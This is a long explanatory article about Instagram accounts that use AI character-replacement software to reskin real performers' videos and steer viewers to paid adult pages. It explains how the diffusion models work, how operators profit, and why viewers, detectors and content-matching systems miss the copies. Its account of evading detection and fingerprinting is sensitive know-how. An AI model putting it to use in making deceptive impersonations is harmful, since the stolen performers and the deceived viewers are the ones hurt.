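Nobody knows how many accounts do this. Mantzarlis stopped looking two years ago after finding 900, and thought he could easily have found another 900. He told 404 Media that he stopped only because Instagram restricted the account he was using to collect them, though Koebler said on Marketplace that Mantzarlis gave up counting.

The number of people behind the accounts is even harder to estimate, because one operator can run many of them. 404 Media later connected a group of accounts featuring AI-generated women who appeared to have Down syndrome. The accounts reused the same profile texts and videos, and some linked to the same payment pages.

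Garbage Day found a similar set of accounts when it traced Tiffany Sloane, the persona used to copy George Brett Olson's stand-up set. Using image searches and AI-detection software, the newsletter found several TikTok accounts under her name from June and July 2026. Two showed her in invented school assemblies, and another showed her outfits. A YouTube channel posted two comedy clips and then stopped. A second persona, Raven Jade, had a profile picture set at the same food-truck park in Austin, Texas, and may belong to the same operator. The newsletter concluded that somebody had spent months trying different content until the stolen comedy caught on.

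Those abandoned accounts show failures that usually go unreported. Nobody wrote about them at the time, and nobody would have looked for them if the Instagram account hadn't become famous. Reporters find accounts because Instagram recommends them or an angry creator points one out, and both favour successful accounts. The typical AI persona is probably closer to the YouTube channel with two videos than to Tiffany Sloane, with 300,000 followers.

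Very few operators have spoken publicly. The fullest account comes from "Sam", a 22-year-old medical student in northern India, whom the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED interviewed for *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*. In January 2026 he started posting as Emily Hart, a blonde American nurse who supported Donald Trump. He had already tried online fitness coaching, tutoring and selling study notes. He copied the general idea from another AI persona, a blonde soldier who posed with Trump. An earlier Indian persona had failed, as did a liberal American one he tried later.

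Sam mostly posted AI-generated still pictures because his videos were less convincing. He therefore isn't a reskinner, and his case isn't a reliable guide to who made Gracie. But it shows that an operator need not live in the persona's country, be the same sex as the persona or know much about video. Sam told paying subscribers that Emily was artificial, and was surprised when some answered that they had guessed and didn't care, because they liked her politics.

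### How the accounts make money

Most of these accounts use free clips and photos to advertise a paid page, as Gracie's did. Operators earn money from subscriptions, tips and sales of individual pictures, and many use bots to chat with customers. Koebler said some guides tell operators that they are in the "loneliness business" rather than pornography.

Other operators sell lessons in the method. The person behind Emily Pellegrini, an early AI persona, turned her account into an advertisement for a class on making AI influencers, priced at about $250. Krogstad's rabbit served a similar purpose. The clip only has to be popular enough to suggest to would-be students that the method works, so it doesn't need to show a sexualised woman. Such an operator may also earn more from the lessons than from using the method, though nobody has published sales figures. Tina Kendall, the online culture researcher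 who spoke to the BBC, also mentioned cryptocurrency products and the payments that platforms make for popular content.

The account that copied Hanas had a little over 90,000 followers. The following calculation uses invented rates to illustrate what it might earn. If 0.1 per cent of the followers subscribed at $10 a month, about 90 people would pay a total of $900 a month. If the site took a 20 per cent commission, the operator would keep $720. The $10 price is reasonable, since Avellino charged $5 and Skye $20, but the 0.1 per cent is a guess, and the result depends on it.

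The few published figures don't do much to improve the guess.

| Account | Followers | Monthly income | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 90,000 | $720 | Assumed rates |
| Tiffany Sloane | Over 300,000 | A couple of hundred dollars at most | Garbage Day's estimate from public likes |
| Emily Hart | About 15,000 | A few thousand dollars | The operator's own statement |
| Unnamed face-swapper | Not given | About $20,000 | Anonymous forum post reported by Sternlicht |

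Sloane had more than three times as many followers as in the illustration, but perhaps a quarter of the income. At $10 a month per subscriber, Sloane's estimated $200 a month would come from 20 subscribers, or one in every 15,000 followers. At the same rate, the account that copied Hanas would have six subscribers and earn $60 a month before commission. The $200 estimate could well be too low, because it is based on likes, and the public can't see tips or private sales.

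Sam's reported earnings suggest a much higher income per follower than Sloane's. The Indian broadcaster NDTV, citing WIRED's interview with him, reports that he was making a few thousand dollars a month for 30 to 50 minutes' work a day. He told KQED that he made a few thousand within days of opening the Fanvue page, including tips of $10 and $20 just for replying to messages. If "a few thousand" a month means $3,000, he was making about 20 cents a month per Instagram follower, roughly 300 times Sloane's rate. At that rate, an account with 90,000 followers would make $18,000 a month.

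But Sam had only weeks of good income, because Instagram removed Emily Hart's profile in February for fraudulent activity. Nobody has published his records. The anonymous poster on the developers' forum claimed to have made more than $100,000 between January and June 2024, or about $20,000 a month, but people there have every reason to exaggerate.

Fanvue's own totals are a crude check, but they suggest that earning $20,000 a month is very unusual. According to Blaze Media's *Can you tell the difference between the people on OnlyFans*, the company says it has 200,000 creators and has paid them more than $500 million. That averages about $2,500 per creator over the site's whole history. The average includes real people as well as AI personas, and a few big earners could account for much of the total.

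A small income may be enough for operators, though. Sam said a student job in India, at four hours a day, would pay barely $100 a month. The $720 in the illustration would be more than seven times that, and the operator doesn't have to buy a camera or a racing car, or practice the trumpet for twenty years. Low earnings per account therefore wouldn't stop the copying, and might even encourage operators to run more accounts.

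### What OnlyFans and Fanvue allow

OnlyFans's terms of service still required a label on AI content in May, when ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks such documents, recorded them. The more relevant rule here is that the content must show the verified account holder, which Passionfruit's *The Ins and Outs of Using AI on Onlyfans Without Being Banned* also explains. This rule lets a real woman use AI to change her own pictures but doesn't allow a page for an invented woman. In 2024, Sternlicht described a stricter policy that barred creators who used AI from making any money on OnlyFans.

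Fanvue accepts invented people. According to *Fanvue as Synthetic Creator Marketplace*, an analysis by Sacra, a company that researches private businesses, Fanvue allows wholly AI-generated material if the account discloses it clearly and doesn't mislead users, and if the material passes moderation and doesn't copy a real person without their consent. This policy explains why Vasari, Avellino and Emily Hart all ended up on Fanvue. Siri Dahl, an adult performer in Los Angeles, told Gazetteer SF that the only creators she had seen with Fanvue links were AI-generated.

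The disclosure rule has limited effect. Indicator found that most of its six personas weren't disclosed as artificial on Instagram, and that their operators seemed to have arranged the Fanvue profiles to partly hide it there too. The ban on copying real people is also hard to apply to reskinning. Gracie doesn't look like Hanas, but she has Hanas's playing and voice, in a video on another company's site.

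OnlyFans used that last point in its reply to LBC about the copies of Aman, the driving instructor. Its AI rule covers what creators post on OnlyFans, so a page could obey the rule while an Instagram account used stolen driving lessons to send it customers. Because the copied videos appear on Instagram and the sales happen on OnlyFans, each company handles only part of the business, and OnlyFans can say that it never showed the videos.

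To pass verification, OnlyFans creators must submit valid identification and two photos of themselves, according to the terms that ConductAtlas quotes. The person who passed verification for the page linked to the Gracie videos could be the operator, a model who paid someone else to promote her without asking how, or someone who let an operator use her documents.

Silverman and Mantzarlis investigated Jessica Foster, an AI-generated soldier with a million Instagram followers and an OnlyFans page. OnlyFans told them that the page belonged to a creator whose identity it had verified. The AI face attracted customers to the page, where Silverman, after subscribing, found pictures of what appeared to be a real woman who kept her face out of the frame. Neither the pictures nor the verification showed who ran the Instagram account.

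This also casts some doubt on Garbage Day's account of Tiffany Sloane. Her OnlyFans account was verified, and detection software flagged its profile picture as AI. Garbage Day concluded that everything behind the paywall was also AI-generated, but a page like Foster's would have given the same result when checked from outside the paywall.

Verification can also fail. Dahl says that fake accounts using her real name and stolen material have appeared on OnlyFans and Facebook. On Fanvue, an invented persona wouldn't necessarily match the photo on anyone's driving licence. In 2024, people on a hackers' forum claimed that Fanvue didn't compare licence photos with creators' pictures. Fanvue didn't answer Fortune's questions about this.

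Even a genuine record doesn't directly help Hanas, who can't look it up. Ashley Suarez got rid of the Elizabeth Reid account without learning who ran it. Instagram twice questioned whether Takedowns.AI had the right to complain on her behalf, so Takedowns.AI wrote to the account and threatened legal action. The account disappeared a few days later. The operator may have been frightened, or may just have started again under another name with someone else's videos.

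## How software replaces a performer and keeps the performance

Whoever made the Gracie video needed Hanas's recording and a picture of the woman who would replace her. Researchers call the task character replacement. The software takes a video and a reference image of a new character, and produces a video in which the new character gives the same performance in the same setting. The reference image can come from an AI image generator, so nobody has to pose for it.

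*MoCha* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) mentions film and television post-production, personalised advertising, virtual clothes fitting and digital avatars as uses for its method. But the method works the same way whether or not the person supplying the video has any right to it.

### Turning noise into video

The systems described here are built on diffusion models, which are neural networks trained to turn random noise into pictures or video. During training, the software compresses a real video into a smaller array of numbers and mixes in noise, and the network learns to estimate how to recover the clean version.

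Xu and colleagues write the mixture as

*z*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*z*₀ + *tε*

Here *z*₀ is the compressed video, *ε* is the noise, and *t* runs from 0 (all video) to 1 (all noise). The network receives the mixture and learns to predict *ε* − *z*₀, the direction from the video to the noise. To make a new video, the software starts with pure noise and moves in the opposite direction.

Suppose one number in the compressed video is 0.8 and the matching noise is −0.4. The mixture halfway between them is 0.2. The direction towards the noise is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2, so moving back from the mixture by half of that gives 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, the original number. When the software generates something new, there is no original number to recover and the network's estimate of the direction is only approximate, so the software takes a series of small steps and makes a new estimate at each one.

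On its own, this process would produce an arbitrary plausible video. Conditions, which are extra information that the network receives along with the noise, steer it towards a particular one. A condition can be a written description or a picture of a face, for example. For character replacement, the hard part is choosing conditions that describe everything the original performer did but not what she looked like.

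### Cutting out one person and painting in another

The older approach breaks the performance into parts and rebuilds it with a different person. *Wan-Animate* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind from the Chinese company Alibaba.

First, the software finds the performer in every frame and blanks out the area she occupies, leaving a video of the room with a moving, person-shaped hole. The software keeps what is outside the hole and generates only what goes inside, which is why a copy can show exactly the same bedroom as the original.

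A second program then captures the missing performer's movements by locating her joints in each frame and connecting them into a stick figure, which records the position of her limbs but not her hair or clothes. A stick figure is too crude to show facial expressions, so the system also crops the face out of each frame and compresses it into a short list of numbers. During training, Cheng and colleagues rescaled the faces, changed their colours and added noise to them. These changes make the network less likely to store the person's looks in the list, so that ideally it records a raised eyebrow but not the shape of the nose.

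The diffusion model fills the hole with the new character, using the reference image for her appearance and the stick figure and face data for her movements. It generates a long video in short segments, using the last frames of each segment to guide the start of the next.

The reference image was probably lit differently from the room, and a woman lit for a studio portrait would look pasted into a dorm room. A separate module therefore adjusts her lighting and colour to suit the scene. To train it, the researchers cut people out of video frames and used relighting software to put them against random backgrounds. The module then learned to restore the original lighting.

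### Where the mistakes come from

Each step loses information, and early mistakes affect every later step. If the software misplaces a finger joint when it draws the stick figure, the diffusion model will generate the finger in the wrong place. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that stick figures can have missing or wrong points and are ambiguous in complex poses. For example, a flat drawing of two crossed arms doesn't show which arm is in front.

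Body shape is another difficulty. When the system animates a character against her own background, it can adjust the stick figure to her proportions. In a replacement, that adjustment could move her hands away from whatever the original performer was holding, so the researchers advise against it and accept that some characters will be deformed. The hole also reveals the original performer's outline, which *SCAIL-2* (Yan, Guo et al., 2026) identifies as an obstacle to replacing someone with a character of a very different build. Gracie is curvier than Hanas, and the AI rabbit that replaced the Norwegian dancer Kjetil Krogstad presumably had ears that extended beyond his outline.

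An instrument makes the problem worse, because it is unclear whether to treat a trumpet as part of the player or part of the background. If the software cuts it out with the player, the diffusion model has to draw a new trumpet from whatever clues remain. If the software leaves it in place, the new fingers have to fit exactly around the old trumpet. Polished brass also reflects the player, so an untouched trumpet could still show Hanas's reflection in the bell while Gracie holds it.

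Yan and colleagues, who work at Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company Zhipu, tested a clip in which a crowd walks past someone playing an instrument. Wan-Animate left dark marks around the player, which the researchers attribute to the way it fills in the cut-out area. MoCha, the newer system from Xu and colleagues, lost the instrument altogether. The example shows that a newer method can make a worse mistake than the older one it was meant to replace, but it is only one clip, chosen by people presenting a competing system, and a crowded street is harder to handle than a dorm room with one person in it.

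### Learning from pairs of videos

A better way to teach the network this task would be to show it thousands of pairs of videos in which two different people do exactly the same thing in the same place. Almost no such pairs exist. Even two takes of the trumpet joke by Hanas herself would differ, and another person couldn't copy her movements exactly.

Xu and colleagues got around this by generating most of their pairs. Of their 100,000 training samples, 60,000 came from Unreal Engine 5, software for making video games, which can render a scene twice with only the character changed. Another 20,000 were pairs of animated faces with matching expressions. The last 20,000 came from videos of real people, without which characters tended to have the smooth, glossy look of a video game.

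MoCha takes the whole original video as input, so it doesn't need a stick figure. Someone does have to mark, in one frame, the person to be replaced. The network then tracks her through the rest of the clip. When the researchers examined which parts of the video the network was using, the marked person stood out in frame after frame.

In *ReXMo*, Wei and Li (2026) started with real videos instead. They used Wan-Animate to replace the people in them, then trained their own system to reverse the change. Given the artificial version and a picture of the real person, the system has to reproduce the real video. Wan-Animate's flaws are therefore in the input, while the system is trained to match real footage.

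Yan and colleagues had used the same method for SCAIL-2 five months earlier, with 59,376 pairs produced by Wan-Animate, MoCha and an earlier system of their own. Each generation of software can make training material for the next. This is one reason to be careful with lists of telltale errors, which may be out of date within months.

Some errors still get passed on. Yan and colleagues found that finger joints often bent incorrectly because the systems that made their training pairs had got the fingers wrong. To correct this, they made pairs of videos in which one had gone through the stick-figure process an extra time and had slightly worse hands, then trained the network to favour the better one. This improved hand movements and other small details, such as the mouth.

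ReXMo still has a separate component for faces, because a small face in a wide shot loses much of its expression when the software compresses the video. Wei and Li trained this component, which follows each face up close, on about 30,000 clips. The newer methods depend less on explicit measurements of the performer, but they still use some.

### What the scores measure

These researchers all report that their systems beat earlier ones. Their tests are quite different from one another, and none closely resembles what an Instagram operator does.

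Cheng and colleagues gave Wan-Animate the first frame of a video and had it reconstruct the rest from the person's movements. They compared the result with the real footage using structural similarity, which is 1 when two pictures are identical. Wan-Animate scored 0.813, and the best of five earlier open systems for animating bodies scored 0.794. This test kept the same person throughout, so it didn't involve replacing anybody. They also showed 20 people videos in which a different character took over the movements, and report that the viewers preferred Wan-Animate to two commercial rivals.

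Xu and colleagues did test replacement. They rendered scenes with one character and then with another, so they had a correct answer to compare with each system's output. MoCha outperformed Wan-Animate and two other open systems, VACE and HunyuanCustom. They also looked at Kling, a commercial service, but left it out of the numerical comparison because they couldn't run it automatically on many videos.

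Wei and Li tested each system with a round trip. The system replaced the person in a real video, then put the original person back into its own output. The real video served as the correct answer, and the closer the final video was to it, the better the score. Because a system that changed nothing would get a perfect score, the researchers also rated how well the new character matched the reference image, among other things. ReXMo did best on that too.

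The table shows some of the results for videos with one person. PSNR measures how closely the pixels match, and a higher figure is better. Facial error measures how far points on the face are from where they should be, so a lower figure is better.

| Test | Wan-Animate | SCAIL-2 | MoCha | ReXMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered scenes, structural similarity | 0.692 | Not tested | 0.746 | Not tested |
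| Rendered scenes, PSNR | 19.20 | Not tested | 23.09 | Not tested |
| Round trip, structural similarity | 0.795 | 0.806 | Not tested | 0.808 |
| Round trip, PSNR | 18.85 | 19.89 | Not tested | 19.91 |
| Round trip, facial error | 0.3345 | 0.3350 | Not tested | 0.2858 |

Scores from different tests can't be compared, since Wan-Animate's structural similarity score is 0.813, 0.692 or 0.795 depending on who set the test. Wei and Li left MoCha out of their comparison, so these figures don't show which of the two newer systems is better.

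MoCha did much better than Wan-Animate on the rendered scenes. Its PSNR was almost four points higher, which means its average squared pixel error was about 40 per cent of Wan-Animate's. But most of MoCha's training data also came from a rendering engine. Xu and colleagues made sure that no scene or character appeared in both the training data and the test, although MoCha had still trained on more images of that kind. For real footage they had no correct output to compare against, so they used automatic quality ratings, and MoCha's lead was smaller. It scored 92.25 out of 100 for keeping the character consistent, and Wan-Animate scored 91.25.

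ReXMo's advantage over SCAIL-2 in the round trip is too small to matter to anyone watching on a phone. Its advantage on faces is larger, with about 15 per cent less error than either Wan-Animate or SCAIL-2. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the extra face component, since ReXMo scored 0.3341 without it.

Pixel scores are also averages over the whole picture. If a trumpeter's fingers take up one per cent of the frame, a system can get them badly wrong and lose very little of its score, provided the rest of the frame is right. None of these scores takes account of sound, so a system could produce a smooth, consistent and attractive trumpeter whose fingers had nothing to do with the tune, with barely any effect on its scores.

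### What has to match in a trumpet clip

A trumpet has three valves, which the player presses with one hand. Each combination of valves allows several notes, and the player chooses among them with her lips and breath. She can play a bugle call without pressing any valves. In a convincing video, her fingers therefore have to move when the tune requires a new combination and stay still when it doesn't. She should breathe before the phrases, and the sound should start when she starts blowing.

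Inventing all of this from nothing would be very difficult. *AVGen-Bench* (Zhou, Lai et al., 2026) tested systems that generate video and sound together from a written description. Its 235 descriptions included music lessons that called for a particular scale or chord, and software transcribed the notes the systems produced. All the systems failed to control pitch reliably. A generated musician could move realistically while the wrong notes played. The study dates from April 2026, and newer systems may do better.

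Generating hand movements to match a known piece of music is also hard. *SKY-Piano* (2026) presents a collection of recorded piano performances and tests software that predicts a pianist's hand movements from the notes and the fingering. For pianists the software hadn't been trained on, the predicted joints were an average of 6.6 centimetres from the real ones. Further training on other pianists in the collection reduced the error to 4.9 centimetres, about the width of two white keys. Some of that error may be harmless, because two pianists can play the same notes with their hands in different positions. But on a trumpet, an error of that size would take the fingers off the valves.

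A reskinner avoids both problems by reusing a real performance. In the Gracie video, the notes are right because Hanas played them, and they fit the movements because both come from the same recording. The software only has to preserve that match, so the technique still depends on the years Hanas spent learning to play.

The trumpet is also easy to fake because its sound comes from vibrating lips, which the mouthpiece covers, and from air inside a tube. A guitar's strings are in plain view, and motionless strings helped to expose "Mila Vasari", the AI copy of Sophie Lloyd. The copy's fingers were also deformed, according to 新京报.

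Those strings may have been motionless because the software redrew the guitar. A stick figure records the player's hand but not the strings, and even a system that processes the whole video may lose such a fine vibration in compression. If the copy had kept the guitar's original pixels, the strings should have moved as they did for Lloyd. This is a guess based on a description of the result, since nobody has published how the operator made the videos.

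The nearest equivalent on a trumpet would be fingers that stay still through a passage that needs the valves. A trumpeter might spot that at once, but most people don't know which notes need which fingers. This is most likely to happen in fast passages. MoCha compresses video frames in groups of four, so at 24 frames a second each group covers a sixth of a second. In a quick run, a player can press and release a valve in less time than that. The compressed version can still record the movement, but very small, fast details are the most likely to be lost. If viewers mostly watch the hands, as the guitarist Mari Zaghete thinks, they are fooled even though they are looking at the part of the picture the software is most likely to get wrong.

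### Changing one name

Replacing "Kellin" with "Gracie" requires speech-editing software, which is separate from character replacement. Speech editing works much like filling the hole in a video. The software removes a word and generates another in the gap, using the recording on either side as a guide to the speaker's voice, pace and pitch. The new word also needs the same room echo and background hiss, or it will sound as if it was recorded somewhere else.

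A single faked word gives listeners less time to notice anything wrong than a longer fake does. The magazine Guitar Player describes a video in which scammers took an old clip of the blues guitarist Joe Bonamassa and added a romantic message to a fan called Lizzie in an AI imitation of his voice. It sounded stiff, as if he were nervously reading from a script. The person who copied Hanas's video could keep her own delivery for everything except the name. Hanas told LBC that "they took my voice and made it say" the new introduction, so the result evidently sounded to her like her own voice.

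The lips are harder to fix. If the new face follows Hanas's original movements, Gracie's lips will form "Kellin" while the soundtrack plays "Gracie". Both names have two syllables and begin with a sound made at the back of the mouth, so the mismatch would be slight and over in half a second. Yan and colleagues leave accurate lip movements for talking scenes to future work. The copier may have corrected the mouth with another program or left it as it was.

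### The tool is unknown

Nobody has identified the software behind the Gracie video. It could have been an open system such as Wan-Animate, which other researchers were running by January 2026, or SCAIL-2, whose code and trained model Yan and colleagues published in June. It could equally have been a commercial service like Kling. ReXMo is unlikely, because in November, when Hanas found the copies, Wei and Li had only promised to release their code.

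Someone might be able to narrow down which tool was used by checking the clip frame by frame for dark edges or badly bent fingers. But three of the copies are no longer on Instagram, and the platform's video compression can blur small details. Knowing the tool wouldn't necessarily help Hanas much, because if the operator had downloaded an open system, it would keep working even if its developers withdrew it.

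## Tests of whether viewers and software can recognise a copy

A stranger who scrolls past the Gracie video may not realise that AI made the woman in it, though detection software might flag it. But knowing that Gracie is artificial doesn't reveal that her performance was copied from Hanas. Finding the source takes content matching, in which software compares new uploads with a protected video. A match doesn't show that AI was used, since an ordinary repost would match too.

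Success at one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence of success at the others. Hanas most needs a way to match a copy to its original. Viewers who recognise that a woman is AI-generated might unfollow the account, and a platform that recognises it can label the account, but neither response addresses Hanas's complaint that the video is hers.

### What viewers notice

Untrained viewers do only a little better than guessing. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) showed 87 people 36 clips, half real and half AI-generated, and had them label each clip as one or the other. The viewers were right 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

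Results varied widely by type of clip. People recognised 79 per cent of the clips that software had animated from a still picture, 49 per cent of those made by outpainting, in which software extends a video beyond its original edges, and only 43 per cent of those generated from a written description. Outpainting is the closest of the three to reskinning because both combine real and generated material in the same frame, although reskinning keeps the surroundings and replaces the person in the middle. There were only six clips of each type, so one or two unusually convincing ones could explain the gap between 43 and 49 per cent.

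The same viewers mistook more than a third of the real clips for AI, which supports bass player Becky Baldwin's complaint about being lumped in with the fakes.

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports similar figures from a much larger experiment. Reviewers judged 1,812 real videos and 16,038 generated ones, with three people judging each. They could answer "real", "generated" or "uncertain", and could consult a sheet of 16 still frames. They correctly identified generated videos in 60.3 per cent of judgments. For real videos, they were correct in 71.9 per cent of judgments and answered "generated" in 22.8 per cent.

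Those error rates would cause more trouble on Instagram than in the experiment, where most of the videos were fake. If, hypothetically, 50 of every 1,000 reels in somebody's feed were AI-generated, a viewer with the reviewers' error rates would correctly identify about 30 of them. The viewer would also mistake about 217 real reels for fakes, so about seven in eight of the reels they flagged would be real.

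Partly altered video seems to be harder still. *FakeParts* (2025) examines real footage in which AI has changed only one area of the picture or a few moments. Even when viewers were told to look for AI content, their detection rates were over 40 per cent lower than for traditional deepfakes. Viewers might do better with Gracie than that result suggests, because the study emphasises subtle changes and Gracie has a whole new body in a low-cut dress.

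Sound is another difference between the experiments and the copies. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) compared human-made videos with AI clips on the same topics, made with OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney in the style of ordinary social media posts. It showed all the videos without sound, partly because the AI videos often had obvious mismatches between sound and picture. A reskinned video keeps the original audio, so it mostly lacks such obvious mismatches. But a trumpeter watching without sound can't notice that the fingers don't fit the tune.

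That study also found that people who were overconfident about spotting AI video were more willing to share videos. This doesn't prove that overconfidence causes sharing, but if it does, overconfident viewers help an operator both by believing the persona is real and by sharing her videos.

Groups may be better than individuals at spotting AI-generated media. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studies the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, where people examine suspicious pictures and videos together. It also cites an experiment in which training improved people's detection of AI-generated faces. But people visit that forum because they already have doubts, while most people watching Gracie will just be scrolling. The comedian Olivia Carter told AFP, in the report published by The Standard, that she was most upset that commenters under the copy of her joke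 took the AI woman for a real person. An account's owner can also delete comments that point out the fake.

Recognising the fake may not cost the operator much anyway, as Emily Hart's more relaxed subscribers showed.

### Why partly real video confuses detectors

A detector is usually a neural network trained on real and generated videos. It gives each new video a score for how artificial it seems. Researchers often summarise a detector's performance as its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen fake above a randomly chosen real video. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

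*Reality Perception Gap* (2026) includes a test of detectors on character replacement, using videos made with Alibaba's Wan-Animate. The detectors split into two groups, which the researchers attribute to the signs of AI being all on the new character, since the rest of the scene is genuine. This helps detectors that respond to the appearance of the generated area, but detectors that rely on the whole scene, or on how it changes over time, have a largely real video to assess.

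In principle, a platform could use this by running both types of detector. If one detected an artificial person and the other detected a genuine room, the disagreement might suggest that somebody had replaced the performer. This would need testing, because detectors disagree for many other reasons.

Most of the detectors did even worse when AI had changed only the lighting of a real video. Two of them, RINE and Skyra-RL, fell well below chance, tending to rate the altered videos as more genuine than the untouched ones. The researchers conclude that altered real videos are especially hard for detectors that can examine only the video itself.

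The detectors' rankings also depended on which software had made the fakes. The four detectors with the best overall results did much worse on videos from the generator SkyReels-V3, and one of them did no better than chance. Two other detectors, GenD and RINE, improved. The result of checking the Gracie video would therefore depend partly on the choice of detector and partly on the operator's tool, which is unknown.

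Some AI systems can also search for the original footage behind a suspicious video. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) tests models on this. One of its examples is a first-aid tutorial in which AI has replaced the instructor's face, similar to what happened to Aman, the driving instructor. The replacement is hidden among ordinary edits, such as trimming, which are easy to mistake for the main problem.

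In another example, a model correctly detected that someone had added shots of people reacting to a performance, but it attributed the AI-generated shots to a different real event. A system like this could plausibly match Hanas's video with Gracie's and still give a moderator the wrong explanation of how one was made from the other.

### Labels on AI content

Instagram also relies on labels, which creators can add themselves and Meta can add when it detects AI. On 2 December 2026, Meta announced that posts containing realistic AI-generated pictures, video or sound must carry a label. According to Engadget's *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content*, the earlier labels were easy to ignore, and Meta applied them "extremely inconsistently". Accounts that left them off faced no penalty.

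That is a journalist's judgment, and there is little other evidence besides Indicator's six mostly undisclosed personas and the case of Tiffany Sloane. Garbage Day found that Sloane had an "AI-generated profile" label on Instagram, which had removed her posts by then. Her Facebook page was still publishing fake comedy clips with no label, even though Meta owns both sites. Neither example gives a rate for Instagram as a whole.

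Meta's detection partly depends on information inside the file. Business Today's *Instagram may limit reach of AI content without labels* names two standards, C2PA and IPTC, which let software record that AI generated or changed a picture or video. The record helps only if the operator's software adds it and nothing removes it before the upload. Meta acknowledges that its system can miss AI content and can flag content that isn't AI.

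If Meta catches an unlabelled post, it stops recommending the post to people who don't follow the account, and it can stop recommending a repeat offender's whole profile. Profiles built around an AI persona need a separate label, and MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* reports that they become "non-recommendable" without it. Losing recommendations would hurt the account behind Gracie, which needs to reach strangers.

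But Meta says creators can become eligible for recommendations again by disclosing their use of AI, as quoted in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The operator can therefore regain eligibility by admitting that Gracie is AI. Harrison Dupré also doubts that Meta will enforce the rule well, given how much realistic AI material it has left up. Even if enforced perfectly, the rule would still allow a labelled copy of Hanas's video to advertise the same OnlyFans page.

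### How software finds the original

Content-matching software reduces each protected video to fingerprints, short strings of numbers that describe its frames or sound. It fingerprints every new upload the same way and looks for similar fingerprints in its library.

In a simple version, the software shrinks a frame to a grid of eight by eight grey squares, then writes 1 for every square brighter than average and 0 for every darker one. A computer can quickly compare the resulting string of 64 digits with a huge number of others. Shrinking the video or saving it at lower quality changes few of the digits.

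Replacing the performer changes more of the digits. If Hanas fills 24 of the 64 squares and Gracie's different hair, body and clothes flip half of those digits, the two frames differ in 12 places. A bright pink dress could also shift the average and flip a few digits in the background. Two frames from unrelated videos would differ in about 32 places if their digits were random, so the copy is still much closer to the original.

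If the software allows up to 10 differences, it misses the copy. Allowing 16 catches it, but raises the chance that two random frames match from about one in 100 million to about one in 26,000. On a site with millions of videos, each containing hundreds of frames, that would cause many false alarms. Real videos also resemble each other more than random data does, especially when many are filmed in bedrooms.

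Requiring a run of matching frames in the right order removes many false alarms. A reskinned video should still pass that test if its frames are close enough, because it keeps the original's timing. Close-ups are harder to match. If the performer fills 48 squares and half of them flip, 24 digits differ, which is too many for either threshold. A copy of Paige Davis's joke, which she filmed sitting in a car, may therefore be harder to match than a copy of someone playing a trumpet across a room.

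Commercial systems are more sophisticated than this, and the numbers are only an illustration. But the finding about Wan-Animate in *Reality Perception Gap* suggests that the principle still applies, because a matching system can use the same unchanged background and camera movement that mislead some detectors. The benchmark tested detection, so it gives no success rate for matching.

The advantage disappears if the operator changes the room too. In *Meta expands content protection to Instagram*, Hutchinson (2026) points out that AI can put a reskinned version of a video in a different setting, and wonders how Meta's system will handle such copies.

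Sound fingerprints record which frequencies are strongest at each moment. They identify a particular recording, so they would normally distinguish Hanas's performance from another trumpeter's version of the same tune. They fail if the operator replaces the sound. Transcript matching, which converts speech into text and compares the words, still works when the picture and the voice have both changed. It fails if the operator translates the joke, as some of the French comedy accounts did, or if nobody speaks.

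### Instagram's content protection tool

Meta already had matching software for companies and other large rights holders. Meta's *How we protect intellectual property (IP) rights* describes Rights Manager, which compares videos on Facebook and Instagram with reference files that the owners supply. An owner can block a matching video, monitor it, report it or claim the advertising money it earns. Meta also uses Audible Magic, a service that stops other people from viewing an upload when its sound matches a recording.

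In November 2025, Meta offered individual creators on Facebook a simpler tool. According to Meta's *Content protection* (2025), it uses the same matching technology as Rights Manager to look for full and partial copies. It protected only reels that creators had posted to Facebook or shared there from Instagram, but it searched both sites for copies. An eligible creator could therefore have found Instagram copies a year before Hanas's case if she had also put the original on Facebook. Nobody has reported whether Hanas did this.

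The Instagram version launched on 17 November 2026. Hutchinson quotes Instagram as saying that the tool "automatically looks out for visual matches of your original videos" and reports that it alerts the creator to them. According to Infobae, an Argentine news site that draws on Instagram's help pages, a creator needs a professional account that mostly publishes original material, follows the community rules and hasn't repeatedly posted other people's work. Instagram publishes no exact cut-off. It notifies the people who qualify, and others can apply for a review.

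Reports disagree about whether Instagram's tool automatically protects videos posted before a creator enrolled. According to No Film School's *Instagram Launches New Way to Protect Your Content*, the tool automatically protects every original video posted after enrolling, but creators have to select earlier ones by hand. Infobae reports that, according to Instagram's help pages, eligible older videos are also protected automatically. It advises creators to check the list in the tool and add whatever is missing. Hanas's video was more than five years old, so without that check the software might not look for copies of it.

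When the tool finds a copy, it shows the creator how many views the copy has and how much of it matches. If 30 seconds of a one-minute post contain protected material, the match is 50 per cent. The percentage measures length, so it doesn't indicate how similar the pictures are. A reskinned version of a whole video could score close to 100 per cent if the software recognised it.

The creator then has four choices, and can change her mind later.

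| Choice | Does the copy stay visible? | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Track | Yes | The creator can follow how the copy performs |
| Hide | No, on either Instagram or Facebook | The copying account receives no direct penalty |
| Credit | Yes | An "original by" label links to the creator's video or profile (Instagram copies only) |
| Release | Yes | The creator gives up her claim, and the copy leaves her list |

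Tracking is the default, so a copy stays up until the creator acts. A credit link might suit a comedian whose joke somebody has reposted. Hanas would presumably hate to see her name under a Gracie video, although the link could at least show viewers where the performance came from.

Hiding a copy would give Hanas what she wanted for that video, but the account could immediately post another. According to Storyboard18's *Meta rolls out new mobile tool to shield Facebook reels creators* (2025), Meta doesn't punish the account that posted the copy because it wants to stop people from using the tool maliciously. Otherwise, someone could get other people's accounts into trouble by wrongly claiming their videos. By contrast, an ownership complaint through Meta's reporting forms can count against an account, because Meta disables repeat infringers in some circumstances.

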